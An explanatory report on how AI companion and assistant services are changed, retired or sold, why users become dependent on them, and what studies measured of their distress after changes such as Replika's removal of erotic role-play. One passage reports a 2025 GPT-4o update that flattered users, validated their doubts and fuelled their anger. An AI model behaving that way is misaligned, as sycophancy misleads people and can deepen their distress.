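# Revocable AI services and the people who depend on them

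## How an AI service can be changed or withdrawn

Most people who use AI don't have their own copy of the model. They type into an app or a web page, which sends the text to a company's servers and returns a reply. The company that runs the service, the provider, can change it, limit it or switch it off without the user's agreement, and so can some of the companies the provider relies on. This makes the service revocable, as email accounts and online games are. It is newer for someone to talk to a revocable service every night and think of it as a friend.

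Services that offer an ongoing personal relationship with an AI character are usually called companion apps. Two well-known ones are Character.AI, where people chat with a large cast of characters, and Replika, which gives each user their own companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports around 3.5 million daily visitors for Character.AI in 2024 and more than 30 million registered users for Replika. Many people also use general assistants for companionship. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 people about their close relationships with chatbots, and 17 of them were using OpenAI's ChatGPT.

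### What produces a reply

Suppose a woman has talked with the same AI companion for a year. One evening she writes that her job interview was today. The companion answers in its usual teasing tone and asks whether the man with the loud tie, whom she had mentioned the week before, was on the panel. She sees one character on her screen, but several components produce its replies, and she controls very little of any of them.

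The tone comes largely from the model, which is a large set of learned numbers, called weights, that software uses to continue a text plausibly, piece by piece. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but she does not have them, and the provider may not either. Replika says its system combines its own language models, third-party models and scripted dialogue. Changing the weights tends to change the AI's manner. In spring 2026 Character.AI replaced several models with a set named Pipsqueak 2. A user quoted in 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* described it as "lobotomized" and generic, and said it tended to narrate action without joining much in the dialogue.

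A company can change a model's weights and keep the model's name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each involving new training, without renaming the model. OpenAI also offers developers a model name, chat-latest, that points to the latest model available to ChatGPT's paying users. OpenAI moved the pointer on 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*, and plans to keep moving it.

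Before the woman's message reaches the model, the provider puts other text in front of it. This text, the system prompt, holds standing instructions about tone and conduct, and users normally never see it. In a companion app, the provider also adds the character's description. According to Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers who supply models to the companion app Chai, the character's creator writes a name, a persona and a sample conversation, which the model reads along with the chat. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), so as the chat grows, Chai keeps the persona and drops the sample conversation, oldest lines first. The provider therefore decides how much of the creator's text the model sees.

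A company can change a model's instructions much faster than its weights. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, published a comparison of the leaked prompts; the earlier one included the instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". Someone who found ChatGPT less warm on Tuesday than on Saturday could not have told whether the new prompt or the restored model was responsible. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand, because it expected the change to be subtle.

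This episode gives reasons both for and against letting a provider alter a model at will. Being able to change the model freely also let OpenAI undo a harmful update within days. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, so a rule requiring users' approval for updates would probably have let this one through.

The man with the loud tie came from another source, the app's memory. A language model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next, so the app stores notes or old messages and gives some of them back to the model each time. Users have some control over this memory, but less than the company does. Replika lets them see, add and delete some memories in a tab of the app, while others belong to a deeper system that draws on the whole conversation history. When memory fails, the character loses its past. One of Zhang and Xie's interviewees had given a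 Character.AI friend an injured leg and later found that the character had forgotten the injury.

Safety filters check what the user writes, what the model produces, or both. The provider sets them, sometimes to satisfy a regulator or an app store, and the user sees a stock refusal or a message that vanishes. Another interviewee, whose ChatGPT companion's messages kept vanishing, said that with a real girlfriend it would be as if "she just disappears out of nowhere". A filter can also change which model replies. ChatGPT at one point began sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to different models, and Do and colleagues record complaints from users who had chosen the old model specifically for those conversations.

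The account determines whether the woman can reach her companion, for how many hours and at what price. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November and limit them to two hours a day until then. A teenager could therefore lose access to a favourite character even if the character itself had not changed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it was going further than its peers and wanted to set a precedent that put teenagers' safety first.

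The terms of service are the contract that governs the account. The provider writes them and commonly reserves the right to change everything described so far. Users notice changes to these terms less than any other kind of change, and may only be told in an email they never open. These changes still matter because the terms govern what the company may do with a user's past conversations.

Users find these layers hard to tell apart. Some of Zhang and Xie's interviewees asked the companion why it was behaving oddly. Others went to forums, where users of the same app shared what they knew about updates and blocked topics. One woman whose chat had stopped working learned online to shorten her own messages, which fixed the problem.

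### Deprecated, retired or merely restricted

Software companies have terms for planned endings, which they use mainly for the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model on the provider's servers. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn, and retirement is the date it stops working. OpenAI deprecated GPT-5 on its API on 11 June 2026 and set the retirement for 11 December. Developers can use the model as before between those dates.

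The labels vary by firm. OpenAI writes "shutdown" where Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes "retired". Anthropic's *Model deprecations* once defined a deprecated model as closed to new customers but open to existing ones; it now describes such a model as functional but no longer recommended. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which rents out other companies' models, uses "end-of-life". AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* warns that its dates may differ from the model maker's, so the same model can have two retirement dates depending on who hosts it.

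Users of consumer apps may get much less notice. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that when Character.AI introduced Pipsqueak 2 on 28 April 2026, it deprecated some older chat styles, including Meow and Soft Launch, by moving them to a "Legacy" menu and planning to retire them around 8 May, ten days later. It retired others, such as Roar and Pawly, immediately, and it switched existing chats to the newest style.

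In *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, Anthropic tells users to keep its deprecation cycle in mind, since it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. It suggests writing instructions that make a new model respond more like the old one, but concedes that such methods have limits. Because the new model has different weights, instructions can only make it imitate the old one, though it sometimes does so well.

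A provider can change a service in many ways without changing the model. It can remove a feature. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the end date for Agent Builder, a tool on its developer platform, and it lists such shutdowns separately from those of models. A provider can also tighten a limit, as Chai did in an experiment that showed users only the last 14 days of their chat history. It can also revise its terms, which may not change anything users see on the screen.

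### Who can force a change

The provider usually makes the change, but a supplier, rights holder or regulator may prompt it. Many providers depend on an upstream supplier, a company whose model, hosting or app store they need to operate. Janitor AI, a character-chat service, lost its API access because of an upstream company's terms. SpicyChat was removed from Apple's App Store, and the app later stopped working for people who had already installed it, so they had to move to the website. Owners of copyrighted characters have pushed Character.AI into deleting personas that users were talking to. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 under regulatory pressure. These cases all come from Do and colleagues' list.

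Bankruptcy can involve courts and buyers in the future of an AI service, as it has with Character.AI. The company filed for court protection on 12 October 2026 and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service was still running, but that it would wind the platform down if no suitable bid came in. On 4 November the court approved rules for the auction, which the company reproduced for users in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the brand, apps and models, with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part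 is $24.7 million, that the deal covers 21 million user accounts, and that state regulators objected ahead of a December hearing.

The accounts are a large part of what is for sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the $10 million deal Smirks and Pangs first signed in November depended on a court order that would move users' chats to the buyer without asking for their consent again. Someone who confided in a character in 2024 chose to share those chats with Character.AI, and the chats may end up with a company that had no part in that choice.

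### Thirty disruptions on nineteen platforms

In September 2026, Do and colleagues published the broadest attempt to sort such events. They define a disruption as a platform-side change that alters or ends a user's ongoing relationship with an AI companion, and they collected 30 from between February 2023 and May 2026. Sixteen of the 19 platforms were dedicated companion systems, including three mental-health chatbots and a robot; the other three were general assistants (ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's Pi). The researchers assigned each event one type, based on what changed, and coded the reason separately.

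| Type of disruption | Example | Events | Safety or regulation | Commercial | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | Soulmate closes | 11 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Limit on the amount or persistence of interaction | Chai shows only 14 days of history | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Limit on the scope of interaction | Character.AI restricts romantic chat for teenagers | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
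| Change of model | Character.AI brings in Pipsqueak 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Change of access channel | SpicyChat leaves the App Store | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Removal of a feature | Replika ends erotic role-play | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 30 | 15 | 11 | 5 |

The reasons add up to 31 because one withdrawal had both a safety or regulatory reason and a commercial one. Eight of the 11 withdrawals closed a whole service, and the other three removed a particular character or model while the platform kept running. Each event is assigned only one type, and some were hard to classify. Pipsqueak 2 counts as a change of model because people could still open the same characters, although Character.AI retired several named chat styles at the same time. The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT counts as a withdrawal because users lost the model itself.

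Half the events had a safety or regulatory reason, which counts in the providers' favour, but the category is broad. It includes Character.AI's own judgement about minors and the closure of the mental-health chatbot Yara AI, but also copyright claims, app-store policies and the supplier's terms that affected Janitor AI. The researchers also took each reason from the provider's announcement or from news coverage, so a company that cited safety but also had a less presentable commercial motive could easily be counted under safety. Money troubles and business strategy led either to closure or to tighter usage limits, and never to restrictions on what people could talk about.

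The counts depend on how the researchers selected the 30 events. They searched Google Play for "AI" and "AI companion", kept 152 apps that people could use for companionship, and narrowed these to the 79 with at least a million downloads. They then searched Google and Google News for each app's name with words such as "shut down", "restrict" and "remove", and ran a second search for services that had closed and so left the store. A change qualified if the platform made it, it affected people who already had a relationship with the AI, and it appeared in an official notice or the news. There also had to be a documented negative reaction from users, unless they had lost the service or the companion altogether.

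Do and colleagues estimate how expressions of distress on Reddit changed around 19 of these events. They acknowledge that the last condition may favour changes that caused visible controversy. It also skews the comparison between types, because a closure qualifies even if nobody complained about it, whereas a model swap does not. The study lists four model changes across all 19 platforms in more than three years, fewer than the five major updates OpenAI made to GPT-4o in a single year. The table is therefore a good guide to the forms a disruption can take, but a poor guide to how often each form occurs.

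## How people come to depend on a service and what leaving costs

How much a change to an AI model matters to a person depends largely on what they have built up on the service and how much of it they could get elsewhere. Someone who uses the model for recipes may hardly notice that a new version writes differently, while someone who has talked to the old version every night for a year may feel that a friend has gone.

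### How dependence builds

Many people come to depend on an AI without intending to. For *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members who discuss their AI partners. They used a language model to classify the community's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. In 10.2% of the posts, the writer had begun the relationship unintentionally, most often while using the AI for a practical task. In 6.5%, the writer had sought a companion. In the remaining posts, the writer didn't say how the relationship began. Writers mentioned ChatGPT far more often than Replika or Character.AI, which fits the pattern, since people use ChatGPT for many purposes.

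The app's memory then accumulates a history that the user often has to maintain. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) examined 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. Some of these users kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten. One copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters.

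The user also learns how to handle a particular model. Members of the community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied tell the AI when a reply sounds wrong and praise it when the tone is right. One member advised asking the companion to describe its style, saving the description and pasting it back in whenever the style drifts, and called the description "voice DNA".

People come to depend on a model at work in a similar way. A freelance copywriter works out prompts that get usable product descriptions from one model. These prompts are tailored to how that model responds, and another model may not follow half of the instructions in them. She then adds checks for the mistakes this model tends to make and sets deadlines that assume its speed.

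Attachment creates a different kind of dependence, in which people want the companion for its own sake. In November 2025, Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for between four months and five years (*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, 2026). One said of being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, "I am not blind. I see that I am." Namvarpour and colleagues report that one user had a panic attack on waking to find the site down, and another kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. A member of the Reddit community had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for the return of a companion on GPT-4o.

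Another service may suit some users, but even a better one doesn't help someone who wants a particular companion back. Some of Eom and colleagues' less attached interviewees said they would switch if a platform harmed them, especially if they could take their conversations along. But one of the young Reddit users thought a character recreated on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion.

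Some disabled people may find an AI service especially hard to replace. One member of the Reddit community, who has borderline personality disorder, wrote that talking with people was exhausting because it meant constantly watching for threats, and that talking to the AI left more energy for human friends. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees had filed a complaint against OpenAI under the Americans with Disabilities Act and was still waiting for an answer more than a month later. These are individual accounts from studies of companionship, so they can't show how many disabled people rely on AI for access. The studies also didn't measure what workers lose when a model changes. The copywriter's case is based on how models respond to prompts.

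It is also hard to say how common any of this is among companion users. Coping with model updates and loss made up 16.73% of discussion in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' sample, but that figure doesn't measure the share of users who were grieving. The sample consists of top-ranked posts, which are the ones that moved other members. It also ends in August 2025, the month OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, when the subject was most painful. A second language model given the same classification task agreed only moderately with the first, so the smaller percentages are rough.

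The study of teenagers is more skewed towards problems. Namvarpour and colleagues searched 895,600 posts for words to do with attachment, distress and overuse, then told a language model to favour passages about dependence when it extracted quotations. They could not verify anyone's age, and in a test on 1,000 posts their classifier missed about a quarter of the posts it should have attributed to teenagers. Eom and colleagues recruited through forums for AI companionship, where few people have given it up. The three studies are good evidence that dependence can develop in these ways, but not of how often it does.

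### What it costs to leave

Exit cost is everything a user loses or must redo when she moves to another service. It includes the hours she spends rebuilding and whatever she can't rebuild. If the new service is worse for her than the old one, that difference counts too.

Suppose a change makes the service worse for a user by an amount *L*, and leaving would cost her *E*. Both are measured in money over the period she expects to keep using the service. She stays as long as *L* is smaller than *E*, so the provider can make the service worse by anything up to *E* without losing her. Economists call this lock-in. The table shows two cases with invented numbers.

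| Invented figures | Companion user | Freelance copywriter |
|---|---|---|
| Work of moving | 20 hours re-entering history at $15 an hour: $300 | 50 hours rewriting and testing prompts at $50 an hour: $2,500 |
| Other losses | The familiar manner, which she would pay $500 to keep | Jobs turned down during the move: $1,500 |
| Exit cost (*E*) | $800 | $4,000 |
| Monthly loss from the change | Price rise of $10, plus a shorter memory she minds as much as losing $30: $40 | 8 extra hours of editing at $50 an hour: $400 |
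| Loss over a year (*L*) | $480 | $4,800 |
| Result | Stays | Leaves |

The companion user is $480 worse off and stays. The provider could impose a loss of almost $67 a month before she left, and its records would show that she had renewed, which is easy to mistake for satisfaction. The copywriter leaves, but only because she expects to do this work for a year. If her contract ended in six months, her loss would be $2,400 and she would put up with the editing. The $500 for a familiar manner is the least certain number, and some people would refuse to put a price on it at all.

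When a provider retires a model outright, the copywriter has to test her prompts on a new model whether she stays or goes, so the $2,500 is no longer a reason to stay and her exit cost falls to $1,500. If the companion's manner has already gone, its user also has less to lose by leaving. A provider that wanted to exploit lock-in would therefore do better with a series of small changes than with one big one.

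Competition for new users gives long-standing users some protection. A provider can't see how hard it would be for each user to leave, and most changes also affect newcomers, who have no history to lose and can choose a rival. Long-standing users have less protection if the provider can treat them separately, for instance by charging extra for an old model that only they want.

### The hold-up problem

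Firms get into the same position with one another. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a man who installs a printing press for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. He spends $1,500 a day running the press and $4,000 a day paying off its purchase, so he just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 for the press where it stands, and moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000.

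Once the press is in place, the first publisher can find an excuse to cut the payment to just over $3,500. The owner's best course is to accept, although he now loses nearly $2,000 a day on an investment that made sense when he made it. This is called hold-up. One side makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other side uses this to get better terms. Hold-up doesn't require a monopoly, since the owner may have had a dozen publishers to choose from before he installed the press.

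A user's history and carefully fitted prompts resemble the printing press in Klein and colleagues' example, because they lose much of their value on any other service. But Klein and colleagues describe a party that unexpectedly breaks an agreement to get better terms. A company that withdraws a flattering update, or bars children from open-ended chat, isn't seeking better terms, though its users can still lose what they have invested.

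Klein and colleagues' main remedy is for one party to own both sides of the arrangement. For an AI user, the closest equivalent is running a model on their own computer, as two of Eom and colleagues' interviewees did, partly for privacy. The parties can also write a long contract, but Klein (2009) points out in *Asset Specificity and Holdups* that such contracts are inherently incomplete, because they can't cover every contingency or define every aspect of performance in terms a court could enforce. A promise to keep an AI companion as warm as it is today would be hard to litigate, and consumers mostly accept the provider's terms without negotiating.

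The remaining safeguard is reputation. A firm that cheats loses future business, which restrains it as long as that business is worth more than the gain from cheating. The restraint weakens when the firm expects no future business. Klein and colleagues argue that even a departing firm has something to protect if its owner can sell the brand. But a company that needs cash within weeks may care more about closing a quick sale than about its reputation.

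The fear of hold-up also does harm, even if the provider never takes advantage of anyone. In Klein and colleagues' account, a publisher may pay for standby equipment it wouldn't otherwise need, and both sides may avoid investments that tie them down. Members of the Reddit community advise one another to keep logs of important conversations. The copywriter might write plainer prompts that work on any model and accept worse results. Providers lose too, since people invest less in a service they don't trust to last.

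### Power, exit and voice

Exit cost describes only the user's side of the relationship. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) proposes a general theory in which power is a property of a relationship, and A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence increases with how much B wants what A controls and how hard or expensive it is to get elsewhere. A has this power even if A never uses it.

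Emerson also compares how much each side depends on the other. A provider needs subscribers but barely needs any one of them, while the companion user may need this particular provider a great deal.

Emerson lists four ways such a relationship can become more equal. The weaker party can want the thing less or find other sources of it. The stronger party can value the weaker one more or lose its own alternatives, typically because the weaker parties band together. One of the young Reddit users, unable to wait for access to return, sought another source by building a replacement platform with an AI coding tool. In the #Keep4o campaign, users tried to band together against the loss of GPT-4o.

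People can also adjust their values until giving in hurts less, which Emerson calls cost reduction. This doesn't change the balance of power. Several of Eom and colleagues' interviewees seem to have done this with privacy, including one who said the "genie is out of the bottle".

Emerson measures A's power over B by the resistance A can overcome in B. This fits a price rise, where the provider wants more money from the user and gets it. It fits the retirement of an expensive model less well, because the provider may want nothing from the user. The user is still dependent, but the harm is a side effect. Whether this exposure to harm also amounts to domination depends on what controls the provider's decisions.

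In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that customers can respond to a worsening service by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Complaints have force because customers might leave, but customers who can leave easily have less reason to complain. His account suggests that people who depend on an AI service would complain a lot but have little to threaten the provider with.

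Some evidence suggests that companies still respond to complaints from customers who can't easily leave. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) compared tweets to major US airlines with the airlines' punctuality. Airlines received more tweets when they were less punctual, especially in markets where they ran a larger share of the flights. They were also more likely to reply in those markets. But a reply doesn't necessarily fix the problem, and passengers with few airlines to choose from don't risk losing a year of conversations, as someone leaving an AI service might.

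Users of AI companions have had mixed results when they complain. After the backlash of August 2025, OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again, at least for a time. Individual complaints were less successful for the people Eom and colleagues interviewed. One said that a lead developer told users they must have prompted the behaviour they were complaining about, and that the company deleted negative posts and blocked people. Another left the companion app Nomi.AI because its team became confrontational with users who raised problems.

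### Whether users choose the risk

A fair objection is that adults understand the risks. They have seen other online services change or close, and they may reasonably prefer a cheap, useful service that could disappear to no service at all. Many also seem to benefit. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' classifier found a clear net benefit in 25.4% of posts and a clear net harm in 3.0%, though the community it covered welcomes happy stories. Eom and colleagues' interviewees could describe the risks in detail and kept using the service. Most wanted some rules but not a ban. This is a good reason not to protect adults by taking the service away.

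Users' consent is less persuasive as a defence of whatever a provider then does. Someone who signed up for help with spreadsheets and fell in love with the AI four months later did not weigh the loss of a partner when accepting the terms. By then leaving was hard, and staying showed only that they would lose more by leaving than they had lost so far. Eom and colleagues recruited interviewees from forums where people who had stayed were easiest to find, so their interviews don't show that informed people generally stay.

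Klein and colleagues address a version of this objection in their discussion of franchises. An ice-cream chain required its franchisees to buy equipment that would lose much of its value if the chain ended the contract. That gave franchisees a reason to keep up quality, but it also let the chain take advantage of them. Klein and colleagues call it "certainly incomplete" to answer that franchisees sign knowing the termination terms, because this doesn't explain what stops the chain from terminating them all once it has finished growing. Users' consent to an AI provider's terms likewise doesn't explain what stops the provider from ending their service.

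The objection is weak when applied to a 14-year-old. It is stronger for the copywriter, who runs a business and can charge for the risk or keep a second model ready. If she works through an API, she can often look up a model's retirement date before she builds anything on it, while the companion user usually has no such date to look up.

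## Changes to companion apps and the distress measured afterwards

In early February 2023, the company behind Replika removed subscribers' ability to engage in erotic role-play with their companions, without announcing the change. People who thought of their companion as a partner found that it now turned them down.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

In March 2023, Tong reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Reuters) that Replika had 2 million users by its own count, 250,000 of whom paid. For $69.99 a year, a subscriber could designate the companion as a romantic partner and get extras such as voice calls. The company had briefly advertised "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures while testing a feature in which companions sent users "hot selfies". Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, said she did not consider the pictures sexual because the characters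 were not fully naked, and that most of the company's ads presented Replika as a helpful friend.

One Replika user, a leathermaker in Denver, had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose. They had started as friends, moved on to romance and erotic role-play, and eventually marked themselves as married in the app. Early in February, the companion began to rebuff him. When users suggested anything sexual, Replika's companions now answered, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Sometimes he recognized the old Lily Rose, but then the replies would turn cold again. Another user said it felt as if the company had "lobotomized" his Replika. Three years later, a Character.AI user used the same word to describe Pipsqueak 2.

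Also in early February, Italy's data protection authority banned Replika, citing media reports that the app gave "minors and emotionally fragile people" access to sexually inappropriate content. Its investigation continued for two more years. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Italy fined Replika's parent company, Luka, 5 million euros in 2025 and that the ban still stands.

The removal went much further than the ban, applying to adults who had paid for the service in countries outside the Italian authority's jurisdiction. Free users had never had access to erotic role-play, but they were apparently affected too, as people reported that their companions' personalities had changed.

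Users posted screenshots of the rejections on Reddit and Facebook and demanded the old version back. *After the lights go out* notes that some adapted to the new behaviour and others tried to rebuild the companion on another service. Replika still did not allow adult content when Tong's story appeared on 18 March, about six weeks after the change. Kuyda later said that the only way to make up for the loss was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were", and the company let existing users return to the earlier version. The offer was for people who had lost a companion and did not reopen erotic role-play to everyone.

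People close to the decision disagree about the company's motives. Do and colleagues attribute the removal to outside regulatory or legal pressure, which fits the timing. Kuyda told Tong that neither the Italian ban nor pressure from investors had anything to do with it. She said she felt she needed to set safety and ethical standards before anyone made her, and that the aim was to allow nothing beyond "PG-13 romance". She also said the company had never promised adult content, and that users had learned to get it from models that weren't built for it.

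Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, contradicted that last point. He said the company put more emphasis on sexual role-play once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Rodichev was running another chatbot company by then, so he too had an interest in the matter. Tong also found that many well-known venture capital firms avoid anything close to pornography because it could hurt their reputation. Two Replika board members from such firms did not respond to questions, and nobody has shown that investors asked for the change.

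The Italian ban is the most likely trigger because the two events came so close together. It doesn't explain why the company also changed the service for paying adults elsewhere. Kuyda's explanation does, and so would wanting to avoid checking users' ages or running two versions of the app. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, a legal article, treats Replika's changes in response to concerns about sexual and emotional violence as beyond question, but notes that users also lost their companions' personalities through frequent updates, without explanation. Protecting minors from sexual content is a good reason to act fast, but even if the company had to act overnight, it could have told its subscribers the next day what it had done.

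### What users wrote afterwards

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika's Reddit forums from January and February 2023. The forums received about 93 posts a day before the app changed on 3 February and about 374 a day afterwards. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. The total number of posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 before the change to 321 after it.

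The share of posts that were negative rose from roughly a quarter to more than a third. To check whether this was a seasonal pattern, the researchers looked at the same weeks of 2022, when the negative share hardly moved. They also checked whether Replika's users complained after every update, and found that the negative share fell by about four percentage points after a different update in June 2023. Both checks suggest that users were reacting to this particular change.

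The team has since published a larger analysis, which Boles reports covers 54,861 posts from forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after a major update to each. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika, and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The two analyses of Replika agree on how negative the forums were after the update but not before it, so the size of the rise depends on how the researchers select and classify posts. Replika's larger rise is consistent with people using the app for intimacy, but the lack of notice may also have contributed, since OpenAI had advertised its update in advance and Replika had not.

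Neither analysis can show how many people were upset. Posting on the Replika forums quadrupled, and people are more likely to post when they have something to complain about. The share of negative posts could therefore have risen even if most users barely minded. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person, though he thinks the average person would react too because of how the apps are designed.

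After Replika's change, posts that used mental-health terms such as "PTSD" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. In the larger analysis, about 20% of the Replika posts that expressed attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health. This percentage is much higher because it excludes posts about other subjects. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression, of which 34 explicitly described mental-health struggles and 32 linked those struggles to changes in Replika. All these figures come from people's own forum posts, and nobody examined the people who wrote them. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* also notes that the available evidence does not establish dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

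### Why a changed companion feels like a lost one

Customers who lose a feature they paid for may be angry without grieving. De Freitas and his colleagues therefore tried to find out whether Replika's users felt about their companions the way people feel about products.

The researchers first asked users to rate their relationships with Replika and with various people, apps and brands. To measure closeness, they showed users seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and asked which pair looked most like the relationship. Users felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, and were also more satisfied with the relationship and felt better supported in it. Only a close family member scored higher. But users felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so the researchers suspected that the sample was more reclusive than average.

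In another survey, 120 Replika users imagined that various things they valued had ceased to exist and rated how much they would mourn each one on a scale from 0 to 100. Replika averaged 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. They expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing a favourite app, and about as disappointed as by losing a car, but they expected to mourn Replika more than the car. This is good evidence that they were thinking of something other than an inconvenience. However, they were predicting their reactions to an imagined loss, and the researchers had recruited them through Replika's own forums with help from its chief executive.

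The researchers propose that users mourn when they believe the companion is no longer the same individual, which they call identity discontinuity. This would explain why users grieve for a companion that, like Lily Rose, still has its name, face and memories of them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes supporting evidence from a survey in the same project. Shortly after erotic role-play was removed, users who thought their companion's identity had changed also reported more mourning and worse mental health. But people who were already unhappy may have been quicker to conclude that their companion's identity had changed.

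An experiment can deal with that problem because the researchers decide at random who experiences which change. They couldn't alter real companions, so they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that the companion behaved exactly as before, and others that it had lost interest in deep conversation and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that the company would let users return to the original version.

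| Imagined update | Mourning, no way back | Mourning, with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The scale for mourning again runs from 0 to 100. A companion's coldness raised mourning sharply, and the chance to return to the old version lowered it by about 12 points, though not to the level of people whose companion hadn't changed. The researchers conclude that Replika would have done better to avoid the change than to reverse it later. Among people whose companion hadn't changed, the offer to return to an old version slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect that the company had altered something they hadn't noticed.

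The last experiment, with 302 users of companion apps, tested whether an improvement could have the same effect. Mourning averaged 14 when the companion stayed the same and 21 when it became better at understanding language. It rose to 40 when participants imagined a companion so capable that it was talking to more than 8,000 other people and was in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that both updated versions were technically more capable. An engineer may therefore see progress in a change that a user experiences as a betrayal, although few real updates involve learning that the companion loves other people.

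These experiments give good evidence that users expect to mourn when a companion turns cold, but weaker evidence that a sense of lost identity is the reason. The researchers assigned the updates at random, but they could not assign the feeling that the companion had become someone else. They measured that feeling and the mourning with questions on the same page, so participants who agreed strongly with one statement may simply have been inclined to agree with the next.

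### Comparing nineteen disruptions

Replika is a single app, and its users lost something they had particularly valued. To find out whether other disruptions had similar effects, Do and colleagues examined the 19 of their 30 collected events that had a clear starting date and enough discussion on Reddit. They used about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it.

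Software classified each post or comment by whether it expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and the researchers calculated the share for each day. They measured grief separately, with a list of words scored for how positive and how emotionally intense they are.

They then used a method called an interrupted time series. Suppose that 5% of posts on a forum express anxiety and that the share has been creeping up for three months. A simple comparison of the averages before and after a disruption would blame the disruption for a rise that was already under way. An interrupted time series instead extends the earlier trend past the date of the change and measures how far the real figures depart from it. In simplified form, the expected level on day *t*, counting from the day of the disruption, is:

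- before the disruption: *a* + *bt* + *c*
- from the disruption onwards: *a* + *bt* + *c* + *J* + *st*

Here *a* is the forum's usual level, *b* is its existing daily trend, and *c* adjusts for whatever is happening elsewhere. *J* is the immediate jump when the disruption begins, and *s* is any change in the daily trend from then on. If *J* is large and *s* is negative, the shock wears off.

The adjustment *c* comes from three Reddit forums that the disruptions should not have affected. One, about films, reflects the general mood on Reddit. Another is about mental health, where the effects of a frightening news event might show up. The third is about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which few people regard as a companion. If anxiety rises on these forums too, the estimated effect of the disruption is smaller.

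The researchers estimated all 19 events together, so that an erratic result from a small forum would not count for too much. They had also coded each event on four yes-or-no questions:

- Did it remove or substantially restrict something that supported the relationship?
- Did it directly affect an especially vulnerable group, such as children?
- Did the provider fail to explain the change adequately beforehand?
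- Did the provider fail to offer any transition support, meaning practical help such as data export, temporary access to the old version or a refund?

The table gives the main results for the immediate jump. Under the model, the true figure has a 95% probability of lying within the interval.

| Comparison | Expression | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disruption, against the earlier trend | Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
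| | Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| | Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Relationship-supporting function lost, against kept | Suicidal thoughts | +45.6% | +10.2% to +90.9% |
| | Loneliness | +35.2% | +2.7% to +77.4% |
| | Stress | +12.3% | −1.3% to +28.0% |
| | Depression | +9.7% | −0.6% to +20.5% |
| No transition support, against some | Loneliness | +49.2% | +7.2% to +108.0% |
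| | Depression | +7.7% | −3.2% to +19.2% |

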